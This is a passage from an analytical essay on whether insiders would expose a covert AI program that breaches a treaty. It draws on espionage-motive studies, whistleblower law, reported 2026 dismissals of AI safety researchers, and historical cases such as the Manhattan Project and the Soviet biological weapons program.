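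Surveillance can deter even an insider who does not fear prison, because it may stop the message from arriving. Suppose a report would have a 50 percent chance of working if it reached the inspectorate, but the state intercepts 40 percent of attempts. The overall chance falls to 30 percent. A committed insider might accept ten years in prison for exposing the program but not for a failed attempt. So the certainty of detection probably matters more than the severity of punishment for this group too, as long as detection comes before the report arrives. An insider who expects to be caught only after the inspectors have the evidence has much less reason to hold back.

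### What does an AI insider stand to lose?

Several of the possible losses require no trial. An employer can dismiss someone the same day, and officials can suspend a security clearance, which effectively ends a career in secret work. US courts have been reluctant to review the merits of clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A foreign engineer on an American H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Prison takes longer and depends on a prosecutor, who would most likely bring charges under secrecy or espionage laws. In some countries, the police can also question or detain an insider's relatives or stop them from traveling, and an insider who escapes abroad cannot always take them along. If Nagin is right that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity,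 the quick losses may deter more people than the prison term does.

Unlike other insiders, well-paid technology workers may also risk losing equity. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered little protection. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that a large penalty does not deter everyone. But the case does not show how many people the terms silenced, because those who sign and say nothing attract no attention. The bad publicity that made OpenAI back down also would not help an insider whose whole project is secret.

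Disputes about motive make retaliation hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objections to a risky product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. Other employees cannot know which account is true and may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly passing confidential information to an outside safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed on October 1, 2026, in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The suspected leak concerned model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

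OpenAI said on October 9 that its dismissal of three safety researchers followed an investigation that found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security breach. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and the three fear that the affair has discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

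The public evidence does not show which side is right. Either way, the case illustrates how an employer can detect private contacts. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A state running a covert program could search phones without asking and treat disappearing messages as evidence of disloyalty.

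The same episode offers an example of futile internal warnings. According to Constantin, twenty House Democrats wrote in a letter dated October 29 that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the security breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. An employee who gets such a reply learns that speaking up internally is useless, and if they then see three colleagues lose their jobs over outside contacts, they have little reason to try anyone else.

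### Where does legal protection stop?

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would forbid companies to punish employees who tell federal agencies, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law or substantial dangers from AI. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to go further than the current proposals. Without such a law, employees depend largely on statutes that protect reports of illegal conduct, and the most worrying AI development is often legal. A treaty would partly solve this problem if the state also wrote the treaty's limits into domestic law, because breaching them would then be illegal.

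California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, includes whistleblower protections for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The engineer in the hypothetical case, who maintains chips, would probably not be covered. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), although its effect on whistleblower rules would depend on the final wording.

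Federal employees have had stronger rights for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* explains that, under the 1989 act, the US Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation and reports its findings to the Board and the agency involved. But legal rights may not change behavior much. In the 1992 survey, witnesses who believed their rights would help them were no more likely to report than those who did not, unless they also knew those rights well. Few did, since 87 percent of witnesses said their agency had never specifically informed them of their rights.

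The act also excludes employees of the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies, who would matter most here. Employees it does cover may take classified information to certain officials, such as an inspector general, but the act does not protect them if they give it to the press or the public. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence employees a route to Congress through their inspectors general, but it did not forbid retaliation. A presidential directive forbade it in 2012 and a statute did in 2014, but all of these routes lead to people inside the US government.

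Governments have serious reasons for this limit. If every employee could decide which secrets to reveal, the state could not reliably keep any. An employee who sees only one part of a program may also misjudge what a disclosure would reveal. A cleared inspector general can examine a complaint without spreading the secret, whereas a foreign recipient might pass the information on or use it against the state, and domestic courts could not control what happened next.

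The argument works only if someone inside the government is willing and able to stop the wrongdoing, which may not be true of a covert AI program. The inspectorate would be independent of the government, but existing law treats it like any other foreign recipient. When states join the treaty, they would have to change their laws to let the inspectorate receive classified evidence of a breach. In a state with independent judges, a court might then protect the engineer. Elsewhere, the engineer's safety would depend mainly on keeping the report secret or leaving the country.

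## Why do people give away their own state's secrets?

Spies and leakers have taken the risks that keep most insiders silent, so their motives are the closest evidence of what might outweigh a long prison sentence. The motives usually given are money, ideology, coercion and ego. These describe many spies reasonably well, but they are a poor description of an engineer who wants inspectors to know that a treaty has been breached.

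### The four motives and their rivals

One list of motives, often shortened to MICE, is money, ideology, coercion and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) traces the list to a memoir rather than to research. Stanislav Levchenko, an officer of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, published the memoir in 1988, nine years after he defected to the United States. Money covers both greed and need, such as a relative's medical bills. Ideology means a shared set of beliefs about how the world ought to be. Coercion is usually blackmail, which Charney and Irvin consider the least reliable way to recruit a spy, because the victim does as little as possible and tries to escape. Levchenko used "ego" to mean a taste for challenge and adventure, but other writers use it for almost any need to feel important.

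Charney and Irvin object that these categories are so broad that an investigator can fit nearly any spy into one of them afterwards. The categories are much less useful for predicting who will spy, since plenty of people want money and hardly any of them sell secrets. They also overlap. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, wanted $50,000 to pay off debts, but later explained that the money mattered because it showed he "was not a failure."

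Systematic research began after 1985, when the FBI arrested John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for about 20 years. The Defense Department then set up a research center on personnel security, now called PERSEREC. The center's first study of American spies, published in 1992, kept money, ideology and coercion as motives but replaced ego with three narrower ones: disgruntlement, the thrill of spying, and ingratiation (the wish to please someone).

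Another government effort, Project Slammer, interviewed imprisoned spies. It reported that they did not see themselves as traitors and had usually not thought of spying until they were already in a position of trust. PERSEREC researchers Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, criticize the project because its interviewers asked different spies different questions and never defined their terms rigorously.

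The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed three convicted spies. Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen were FBI agents who spied for Moscow, and Brian Regan was an Air Force analyst who tried to sell satellite intelligence to Iraq and other states. Based on these interviews, Charney argues that money is often only the surface motive, and that the deeper one is a sense of personal failure that has become intolerable, especially in men. In his account, earlier hurts leave a person vulnerable, pressures pile up, and in a crisis spying seems to solve everything at once.

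Pitts fits this account well. The FBI had posted him to New York, where his salary was so low that he commuted two hours each way and borrowed from his parents. He took about $200,000 from the Soviets, but told a reporter that he had been angry all the time and wanted to hurt the FBI. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) adds some support beyond Charney's three cases. It found that 57 of 173 spies had gone through a personal upheaval, such as a divorce, a death or a new relationship, in the six to eight months before they first tried to spy.

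That is a third of the sample, and the true share could be higher, because information was often missing. But nobody knows how many of the spies' colleagues had a divorce or a death in the family over a similar period and never spied. Charney's account has the same weakness, because many people feel like failures, so at best it helps explain when a vulnerable person acts. All three of Charney's subjects also wanted money from a hostile state, which makes them a poor guide to people who act on principle.

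Other researchers look at the recruiter rather than the spy. A recruiter does a small favor, the target feels obliged to return it, and the exchanges grow. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, had a consulting business with a single client, a friend who paid $800 to $1,500 for each opinion paper he wrote on Asia. The friend was working for a Chinese official. Fondren later took a Pentagon job, and the papers began to include classified material. It is hard to say which of the four motives Fondren had when the arrangement began, or whether he decided to spy at any particular moment.

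### What the Defense Department's studies found

PERSEREC has kept adding cases to one database, so its reports are updates of the same study rather than independent checks on each other. Herbig and Wiskoff covered 150 Americans, the 2008 report covered 173, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209. Most were convicted of espionage or a related crime. The rest include people against whom there was clear evidence but who defected, killed themselves or made a deal with prosecutors.

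Coders worked from press reports, court records and books. They gave each person one or more motives and, where there were several, chose a primary one. In 2002, the researchers broadened "ideology" to "divided loyalties," which the 2017 report defines as a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. The category covers both a convinced Communist and an immigrant who wants to help the country of their birth. Communism accounts for few cases. In the 2008 report, 14 percent of those who began spying before 1980 were committed to it, as were 4 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 14 percent of those who began from 1990 on. That last group of committed Communists was five people, who spied for Cuba or North Korea.

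The table below uses the 2017 report's counts of people. "Main" means the motive was a person's only or primary one. "Any" also includes lesser motives, so the "any" rows add up to more than 100 percent.

| When the person began | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, main | 44% | 64% | 37% |
| Money, any | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties, main | 22% | 18% | 36% |
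| Divided loyalties, any | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement, main | 18% | 7% | 15% |
| Disgruntlement, any | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation, any | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition, any | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Coercion, any | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Money was the most common main motive in every period, though after 1990 it led divided loyalties by only 25 people to 24. It peaked in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed.

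In the 2017 report, money was a motive for 55 percent of the most recent group. The report's summary gives this figure as 28 percent, but that is money's share of all the motives the coders recorded. The 2008 report says that only 7 percent of those who began after 1990 spied solely for money, compared with 74 percent in the 1980s. Both percentages cover only the people who had a single motive. After 1990 that was 14 people in a group of 37, so the 7 percent is one spy.

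The shift from money to loyalty also looks weaker in the later data. In the 2008 report, divided loyalties were the main motive for 17 of the 37 recent spies (46 percent), and money was the main motive for 10 (27 percent). By 2017 the recent group had grown to 67 and money was slightly ahead. Some of the added people had begun after 2007, some were earlier spies who had only just been discovered, and PERSEREC had also begun to count more kinds of offense, such as illegal exports of military technology. Money has probably become less important since the 1980s, but how much less depends on whom the researchers count.

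Few of the spies made much money from spying. Of the 50 people in the recent group whose payment is known, 34 received nothing. This doesn't prove that they were idealists, because across all three periods, half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could hand anything over, and beliefs or loyalties led only about a quarter to refuse money or not seek it.

An engineer who approaches an inspectorate would be a volunteer, so it matters whether volunteers have different motives from people who were recruited. Only the 2002 report separates the motives of the two groups. The percentages below come from its counts and include secondary motives as well as main ones.

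| | Volunteers (94 people) | Recruited by family or friends (22 people) | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 71% | 68% | 66% |
| Divided loyalties | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Disgruntlement | 39% | 5% | 13% |
| Ingratiation | 12% | 55% | 6% |
| Coercion | 0% | 5% | 22% |
| Caught before passing anything | 38% | 9% | 3% |

Money mattered about equally in all three groups, while grievance mostly motivated volunteers, the people who contact a foreign government on their own. Volunteers seem to need a push, which is often anger at an employer. They are also far more likely to fail. Herbig and Wiskoff blame inexperience, overconfidence and the danger of the first contact, when official surveillance may detect the volunteer. A would-be whistleblower would face the same danger on the way to an inspectorate's office.

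### Leakers as a kind of spy

The 2017 report treats leaking as one of five types of espionage, alongside classic spying, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, breaking export controls and stealing trade secrets. Herbig argues that leaks differ from classic espionage mostly in who receives the information first, usually an American rather than a foreign state. The report counts seven leakers, all in the most recent group. It discusses Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency in 2013, but leaves him out of the figures because no court has tried him.

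Herbig finds three common themes in the seven cases. Five of the leakers objected to something they had seen at work, five enjoyed being treated as an expert, and three wanted to help someone. The first theme is the most relevant to a covert AI program, but the database does not list it as a motive. "Disgruntlement" means resentment at how one has been treated, and "divided loyalties" requires another country or cause. Herbig suggests that divided loyalties rose after 1990 partly because the count includes leakers and other new types of offender. If so, some of that rise may reflect people who objected to what their own government was doing.

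Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer, comes closest to the hypothetical engineer. In 2004 the Navy sent him to the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, shortly after the US Supreme Court ruled that detainees there could challenge their detention in court. Lawyers who wanted to represent them asked for their names, but the Pentagon refused, which Diaz believed was illegal. On the last day of his posting, he mailed a lawyer at a civil rights organization in New York a classified list of 551 names, cut into small sheets and hidden in a Valentine's Day card.

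The lawyer suspected the list might be secret and gave it to a federal court, and the judge alerted the FBI. A court-martial sentenced Diaz to six months in prison and discharge from the Navy. Diaz still thought the government had treated the detainees illegally, but admitted there had been other ways to object and was ashamed of acting anonymously. Diaz thought the state was breaking a specific legal rule and gave limited information to someone who was already suing over it in federal court. A treaty whistleblower would do much the same. The case also shows how much it matters whether the recipient may lawfully accept the information, since even a lawyer who was seeking those names did not keep the list.

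### How far to trust the data

The database leaves out people who were never discovered, and they may well have had different motives. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 87 percent of the spies who were caught before passing anything had wanted money, compared with 63 percent of those who succeeded. Half of those who spied mainly for money bought things that seemed beyond their means, which colleagues could notice. If people who spy for money are easier to catch, the studies overstate how common that motive is. The database also omits some known cases, because they remain classified or because prosecutors preferred not to reveal secrets in court.

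Prosecution policy also affects the trends. A policy change in the late 1970s helped triple the number of publicly known cases in the following decade. Before 2009 the government rarely prosecuted leakers, so an official who gave documents to a newspaper out of conscience in 1985 may well be missing from the data.

The recorded motives are informed guesses. Herbig calls the coding subjective and warns that spies tend to justify themselves once caught. In the most recent group, 45 of the 67 people had more than one motive. Motives also change over time. Seventeen of the 150 people in the 2002 report admitted that they began for another reason and continued for the money. The coders' viewpoint may also affect the coding, particularly for leakers, because the research center belongs to the Defense Department and several leakers exposed the department's secrets. The 2017 report attributes Chelsea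 Manning's huge leak of military and diplomatic files in 2010 to ego, idealism and poor judgment, but Manning's supporters would probably accept only idealism as a motive.

The studies include only American citizens who acted against the United States. A treaty would also have to work in countries such as Russia and China, where officials who spy for Washington may have quite different reasons, especially if they cannot vote out their government.

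The data do suggest that this behavior is extremely rare. Millions of Americans have had access to secrets since 1950. If the number were 4 million, the 209 known cases would amount to about one person in 19,000. At that rate, there would be about a 0.2 percent chance that any of the forty people who know about the hypothetical data center would disclose it. This is far below the 9 to 61 percent that the whistleblowing surveys suggested, and it is surely too low, since it leaves out people who gave away secrets without being caught. More importantly, very few of those millions ever learned that their government was secretly breaking a promise to other countries.

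### Three people who revealed weapons programs

Vladimir Pasechnik, Vil Mirzayanov and Mordechai Vanunu did learn of secret weapons programs, and each of them gave a moral reason for exposing one.

Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that worked on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had promised to give up under a 1972 treaty. In October 1989, he used a business trip to Paris to contact the British embassy and defect, three years before Ken Alibek, a more senior figure in the same program. He had doubts about the work before the trip. He said that it had come to horrify him and that he wanted the West to know about it so that someone would stop it.

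Mirzayanov, a chemist at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, stayed in Moscow and went to the press. He acted partly because leaders of the program had received the Lenin Prize in 1991. An article he published later that year attracted little attention. In September 1992 he and a colleague published a more detailed one, without the chemical formulas, in which they said that Russia had developed a new class of nerve agents and was still working on them while preparing to sign a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Mirzayanov objected to the deception and to the danger the work posed to people living nearby.

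Vanunu, a technician at the nuclear complex near Dimona, in Israel, secretly photographed it before losing his job there in 1985. The next year he gave the pictures to the *Sunday Times* in London. He opposed Israel's nuclear weapons and said that Israelis and the rest of the world had a right to know about them. He had already become active in left-wing politics. He seems to have turned those views into a disclosure because he lost his job and then, by chance, met a freelance journalist in Australia who saw a story to sell.

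Vanunu, Mirzayanov and Pasechnik all seem to have objected for some time before an event made them act or gave them the chance. This reading depends heavily on what they said afterwards, when each had good reason to stress conscience. Ordinary spy motives are also possible, since Vanunu had lost his job, Mirzayanov had watched others collect a prize, and Pasechnik gained a new life in Britain. But these motives explain the cases less well. Someone who mainly wanted money would have had little reason to give the story to a newspaper, as Mirzayanov did, and Charney's theory does not fit Pasechnik, the director of a large institute, particularly well.

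Only Pasechnik exposed a breach of a treaty that was in force. The ban on chemical weapons was not yet open for signature when Mirzayanov's article appeared, and Israel had not joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. None of the three went to an international inspectorate. No inspectorate existed for biological or chemical weapons, and the one for nuclear energy had no authority over Dimona.

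### What each motive predicts for AI insiders

**Money.** Leading AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, so the usual rewards for spying would hardly interest them. Only 3 of the 50 recent spies whose payment is known received $100,000 or more, and none received a million. An insider with as much equity as Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk would lose money on such a deal even if they avoided prison. But a foreign state could offer far more for the secrets of an advanced AI system, and high pay doesn't rule out envy. Ronald Hoffman, a rocket scientist, complained that his employer never paid him what he was worth, and sold restricted research to Japanese companies for over $600,000. The technicians and contractors who keep a data center running earn much less than researchers, so a reward from the inspectorate would probably tempt them more.

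**Divided loyalties.** Many AI researchers work outside the country where they were born. Divided loyalties played a part for 17 of the 23 naturalized citizens who began spying after 1990, and for 13 of the 44 spies born in the United States who began in that period. These figures cover only people who spied, so they do not show that immigrants are more likely to do it. Foreign intelligence services also targeted immigrants more often. In the 2002 report, they had recruited 46 percent of the naturalized spies and 17 percent of the native-born. For a covert AI program, it matters most which country the insider feels attached to. An engineer from the rival state might take the secret to its embassy. One from a third country has no obvious reason to favor either side, and might be more likely than a native to see the treaty as worth protecting.

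**Disgruntlement.** Grievance predicts when people act better than it predicts who will act. The riskiest moments for a covert program would be layoffs, canceled projects and lost arguments about safety. The ability to change jobs could make exposure either less or more likely. An angry AI researcher can usually find another job, a way out that Pitts apparently did not see. But people who leave take their knowledge with them. Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee, went bankrupt and then sold secrets to the Soviets entirely from memory. A former insider who has moved abroad could describe a covert program to an inspectorate without stealing any files.

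**Ego.** Recognition was a motive for only 2 of the earliest 68 spies, but for 18 of the most recent 67. It may matter a good deal in AI, where researchers build their reputations by publishing. Researchers in a secret program can't get recognition that way, but outsiders can offer it. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor who leaked intelligence about North Korea to a television reporter, told the FBI that flattery may have played a part, because the reporter kept treating him as a brilliant expert. A foreign company that pays a researcher for "opinion papers" would offer both recognition and money.

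**Coercion.** Blackmail has almost disappeared from the American data. Herbig attributes this to the growing acceptance of homosexuality and to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which had trapped relatives whom Soviet services could threaten. But foreign-born staff may still have family within reach of a government willing to threaten them. If that government runs the covert program, it can use the same threats to keep its people silent.

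### Why loyalty to a treaty fits so badly

Suppose the engineer reports the breach to the inspectorate, wants no payment and has no quarrel with the manager. A PERSEREC coder would probably choose "divided loyalties," because the engineer has put a cause, the treaty, before the government's wishes. But the government ratified that treaty, so the engineer could sincerely claim to be more loyal to the country's public commitments than the officials secretly breaking them. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba without pay, also felt "morally obligated" to act, but she wanted to help Cuba defend itself against American policy. A coder who looked only at how strongly each of them felt would miss this difference.

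The engineer would also behave differently from a spy. A spy's information usually loses its value once the state being spied on learns of the leak, so spy and handler both want the secret program to continue undisturbed. The engineer wants the inspectors to arrive and the program to stop. One visit to the inspectorate might be enough, and the engineer would have to reveal only that the breach exists and where to look. The engineer could leave out the model's design, which a rival state would want most, much as Mirzayanov left out his formulas.

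Someone could still move from one role to the other. An engineer whom the inspectorate ignored might try the rival's embassy, and each request from an official there would be easier to grant than the last. An inspectorate that responds quickly would therefore protect the engineer's country as well as the treaty, because people who want to make a limited disclosure could take it somewhere other than a foreign intelligence service.

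## How did scientists in secret weapons programs justify staying silent?

Pasechnik, Mirzayanov and Vanunu each had many colleagues, almost all of whom kept quiet. Fear explains part of their silence, but many weapons scientists also had a moral argument for it, which was that their country had to do this work because its rival was doing the same. The manager in the hypothetical case gives the engineer the same argument.

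### The argument and its premises

In full, "if we don't, they will" goes like this:

1. The rival is building the weapon, or soon will be.
2. Our own restraint would not stop them.
3. It would be worse for the rival alone to have the weapon than for both sides to have it.
4. So we should build it.

To justify keeping the secret, even someone who accepts all of this must also assume that disclosure would set back their own side more than the rival. That is plausible in a war, but less so under a treaty with an inspectorate, which could follow up a report from one country by looking harder at the other. A government with proof that its rival is cheating could also take that proof to the inspectorate instead of cheating in secret, although it might not want to reveal how it got the information.

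History offers a partial test of each premise.

| Case | Premise it tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, until 1945 | The rival is building it | Germany gave up its bomb project before the United States had a bomb |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Our restraint would not stop them | The Soviet Union expanded its program |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | The rival is building it | The United States had stopped |
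| US nuclear weapons laboratories, 1980s | The rival having it alone is worse | Both sides had it, so nobody saw the alternative |

### Why did scientists stay when the German threat had gone?

The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, at first largely because they feared Germany would build one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1944. He soon doubted he needed to be there, but he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, a tribute to his life.

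*Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay by Rotblat, describes two things that changed his mind. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat also saw how long the work was taking the Americans and concluded that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave.

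The laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick file of reports alleging that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the reports were invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues could not learn from his departure that he thought the original reason for building the bomb was gone.

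Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once a German bomb seemed ruled out. Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), is more cautious about the reasons in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calling the circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, though no less noble.

The scientists who stayed on the bomb project most often told Rotblat that they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and wanted to leave the debate about its future until peace came. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

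Fear of a German bomb had brought many scientists into the project, but none of those reasons for staying depended on it. If that pattern holds for a covert AI program, evidence that the rival is complying with the treaty would persuade only some of the staff to act. The rest would still have an interesting problem to work on, a career and a new justification for continuing.

### The Chicago poll and the Szilard petition

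By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were debating what to do about Japan. The laboratory's director, the chemist Farrington Daniels, polled them. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a quick surrender at the least cost to US forces | 23 | 15% |
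| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The result can be read as either opposition to using the bomb or acceptance of it. Eighty-five percent wanted something other than the most effective military use straight away, but 87 percent chose one of the first three options, all of which allowed full use if Japan kept fighting. The most popular option is ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean dropping the bomb on a military target. Scientists advising the government had already gone further and found "no acceptable alternative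 to direct military use" (reprinted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008).

The same month, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a petition urging President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, lists 70 signers in Chicago. Others signed at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, including Gest, who wrote the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The petition had no effect, and scientists began to organize publicly only after the bombs fell on Japan, according to *Physics Today*.

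The poll and the petition were protests inside the project rather than disclosures. Daniels had the questions marked "Secret," delivered them in person, and then destroyed every copy. Even people who strongly opposed using the bomb on a city treated its existence as a secret they had to keep.

A few people in the Manhattan Project did disclose it to the Soviet Union. One of them, the physicist Theodore Hall, later said that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, whereas the usual argument for staying silent was based on the fear of an enemy monopoly.

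### A treaty broken by 60,000 people

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest historical parallel to a covert AI program. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975 while expanding what became the largest biological weapons program in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. At its peak in the late 1980s, the program employed more than 60,000 people and had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax, Ken Alibek told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998). About half of those people worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency where Alibek was deputy head at the time of the peak.

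Zilinskas writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that the program violated international law for more than 20 years. Pasechnik was the first of its scientists to defect, in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and 14 years after it ratified the treaty.

If the rate of one known disclosure among 60,000 people applied to the forty people who know about the hypothetical data center, the chance that any of them would disclose would be less than 0.1 percent. Many of the Soviet staff did not know what their work was for, but even if only one in ten did, the chance would still be under 1 percent. These figures are probably too low for a more open country, or for any country where an inspectorate has an office. Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad, and the convention had no inspectorate for them to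 visit, because the two superpowers had removed verification from the draft.

#### What the staff heard

Alibek describes his recruitment in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). In 1975, when he was 25 and about to graduate from medical school, a visitor to the school offered him secret work connected with "biological defense." Alibek assumed that this was not the whole truth but was too flattered to care. At his first posting, a KGB officer told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and added, "we believe that the Americans are lying." The conversation lasted five minutes, and no official raised ethics with Alibek again.

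The officer did not hide the breach, so Alibek easily recognized it. But he did not judge it to be wrong, because he believed what the officer told him. His schools had taught him that the capitalist world wanted to destroy his country.

Every former scientist whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings about an American program, but some had found them a crude appeal to patriotism. These skeptics kept quiet too, so a state can keep its scientists silent without convincing all of them that its program is defensive. People who doubt this claim may still assume that their colleagues believe it, which makes it dangerous to speak up.

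Alibek had doubts of a different kind. In the evenings he and the other recruits argued about their work, and one of them asked how doctors could do this. After four months Alibek had his father, a wounded war veteran, ask the defense minister to reassign him. The minister replied that the country could not spare Alibek, who felt trapped at first and then proud. He enjoyed the laboratory work, the army promoted him, and nobody in his group left.

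#### What Alibek saw in America

In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected four American sites. By then he had lobbied to close the Soviet program and had come to doubt that the United States had much of one. But at a briefing before the trip, a military intelligence officer showed satellite photographs of suspicious buildings, and Alibek began to wonder whether his bosses had been right about the American program.

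The suspicious buildings turned out to be ordinary. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, a round structure that looked like a test chamber held road salt, which a colonel confirmed by tasting it. The site had two anthrax specialists, compared with 2,000 in the Soviet program. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Alibek found a dusty floor and a notebook from 1973, and he met scientists doing medical research in a former weapons plant. Another colonel stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to verify what it was.

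Alibek concluded that the Americans had stopped. The military members of the delegation saw the same sites and disagreed. The head of Biopreparat, who had asked for evidence of American weapons before the trip, attached a summary to the delegation's report, claiming that the delegation had found it. Alibek then resigned, and he fled to the United States in 1992.

Inspection can therefore change an insider's mind, but probably only if that person is ready. Events besides the visit also influenced Alibek. The Soviet Union dissolved while he was abroad, and as a Kazakh he felt like a foreigner in the new Russia. He wrote the memoir in his adopted country, where he had reason to present himself as someone his old government had deceived. Still, a treaty inspectorate could let engineers from each state join its visits to the other, so that they could compare what they saw with what their managers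 had told them.

#### How false was the justification?

The accusation against the United States had once been true. Alibek and Handelman describe American and Soviet programs that ran in parallel until 1969, sometimes testing the same germs within a year of each other. In November of that year, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile in front of reporters. Soviet officials were unimpressed, and the Soviet health minister complained that his 1972 tour of former weapons laboratories was superficial.

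Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but may not have told the people below them. Alibek came to see the American threat as a fiction that gave the staff a sense of urgency. Some of the program's supporters had other motives. Yury Ovchinnikov, the biologist who did most to persuade the leadership, wanted to modernize Soviet genetics and apparently believed that the government would pay for weapons but not for medicines. Several former scientists said that biological weapons did not interest him.

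An American scientist who had warned in 1969 that US restraint would not stop the Soviets would have been right, but the Soviets had no inspections to confirm that the restraint was real. The case is good evidence that a promise nobody can check does not reassure a rival, but much weaker evidence that a treaty with inspectors would also fail to.

Pasechnik's disclosure did not end the program either. Staff cleaned up the sites before British and American inspectors visited in 1991. "These people just sat there and lied to us," one inspector said (*The New Yorker*, quoted in CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*). More scientists from the civilian side began to talk after Pasechnik defected. By 2016, the officers who ran the military side had still said nothing, except to deny that the program existed or that it was offensive. They had presumably gone through stricter vetting, and they could still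 lose a great deal by talking.

### How weapons work comes to feel moral

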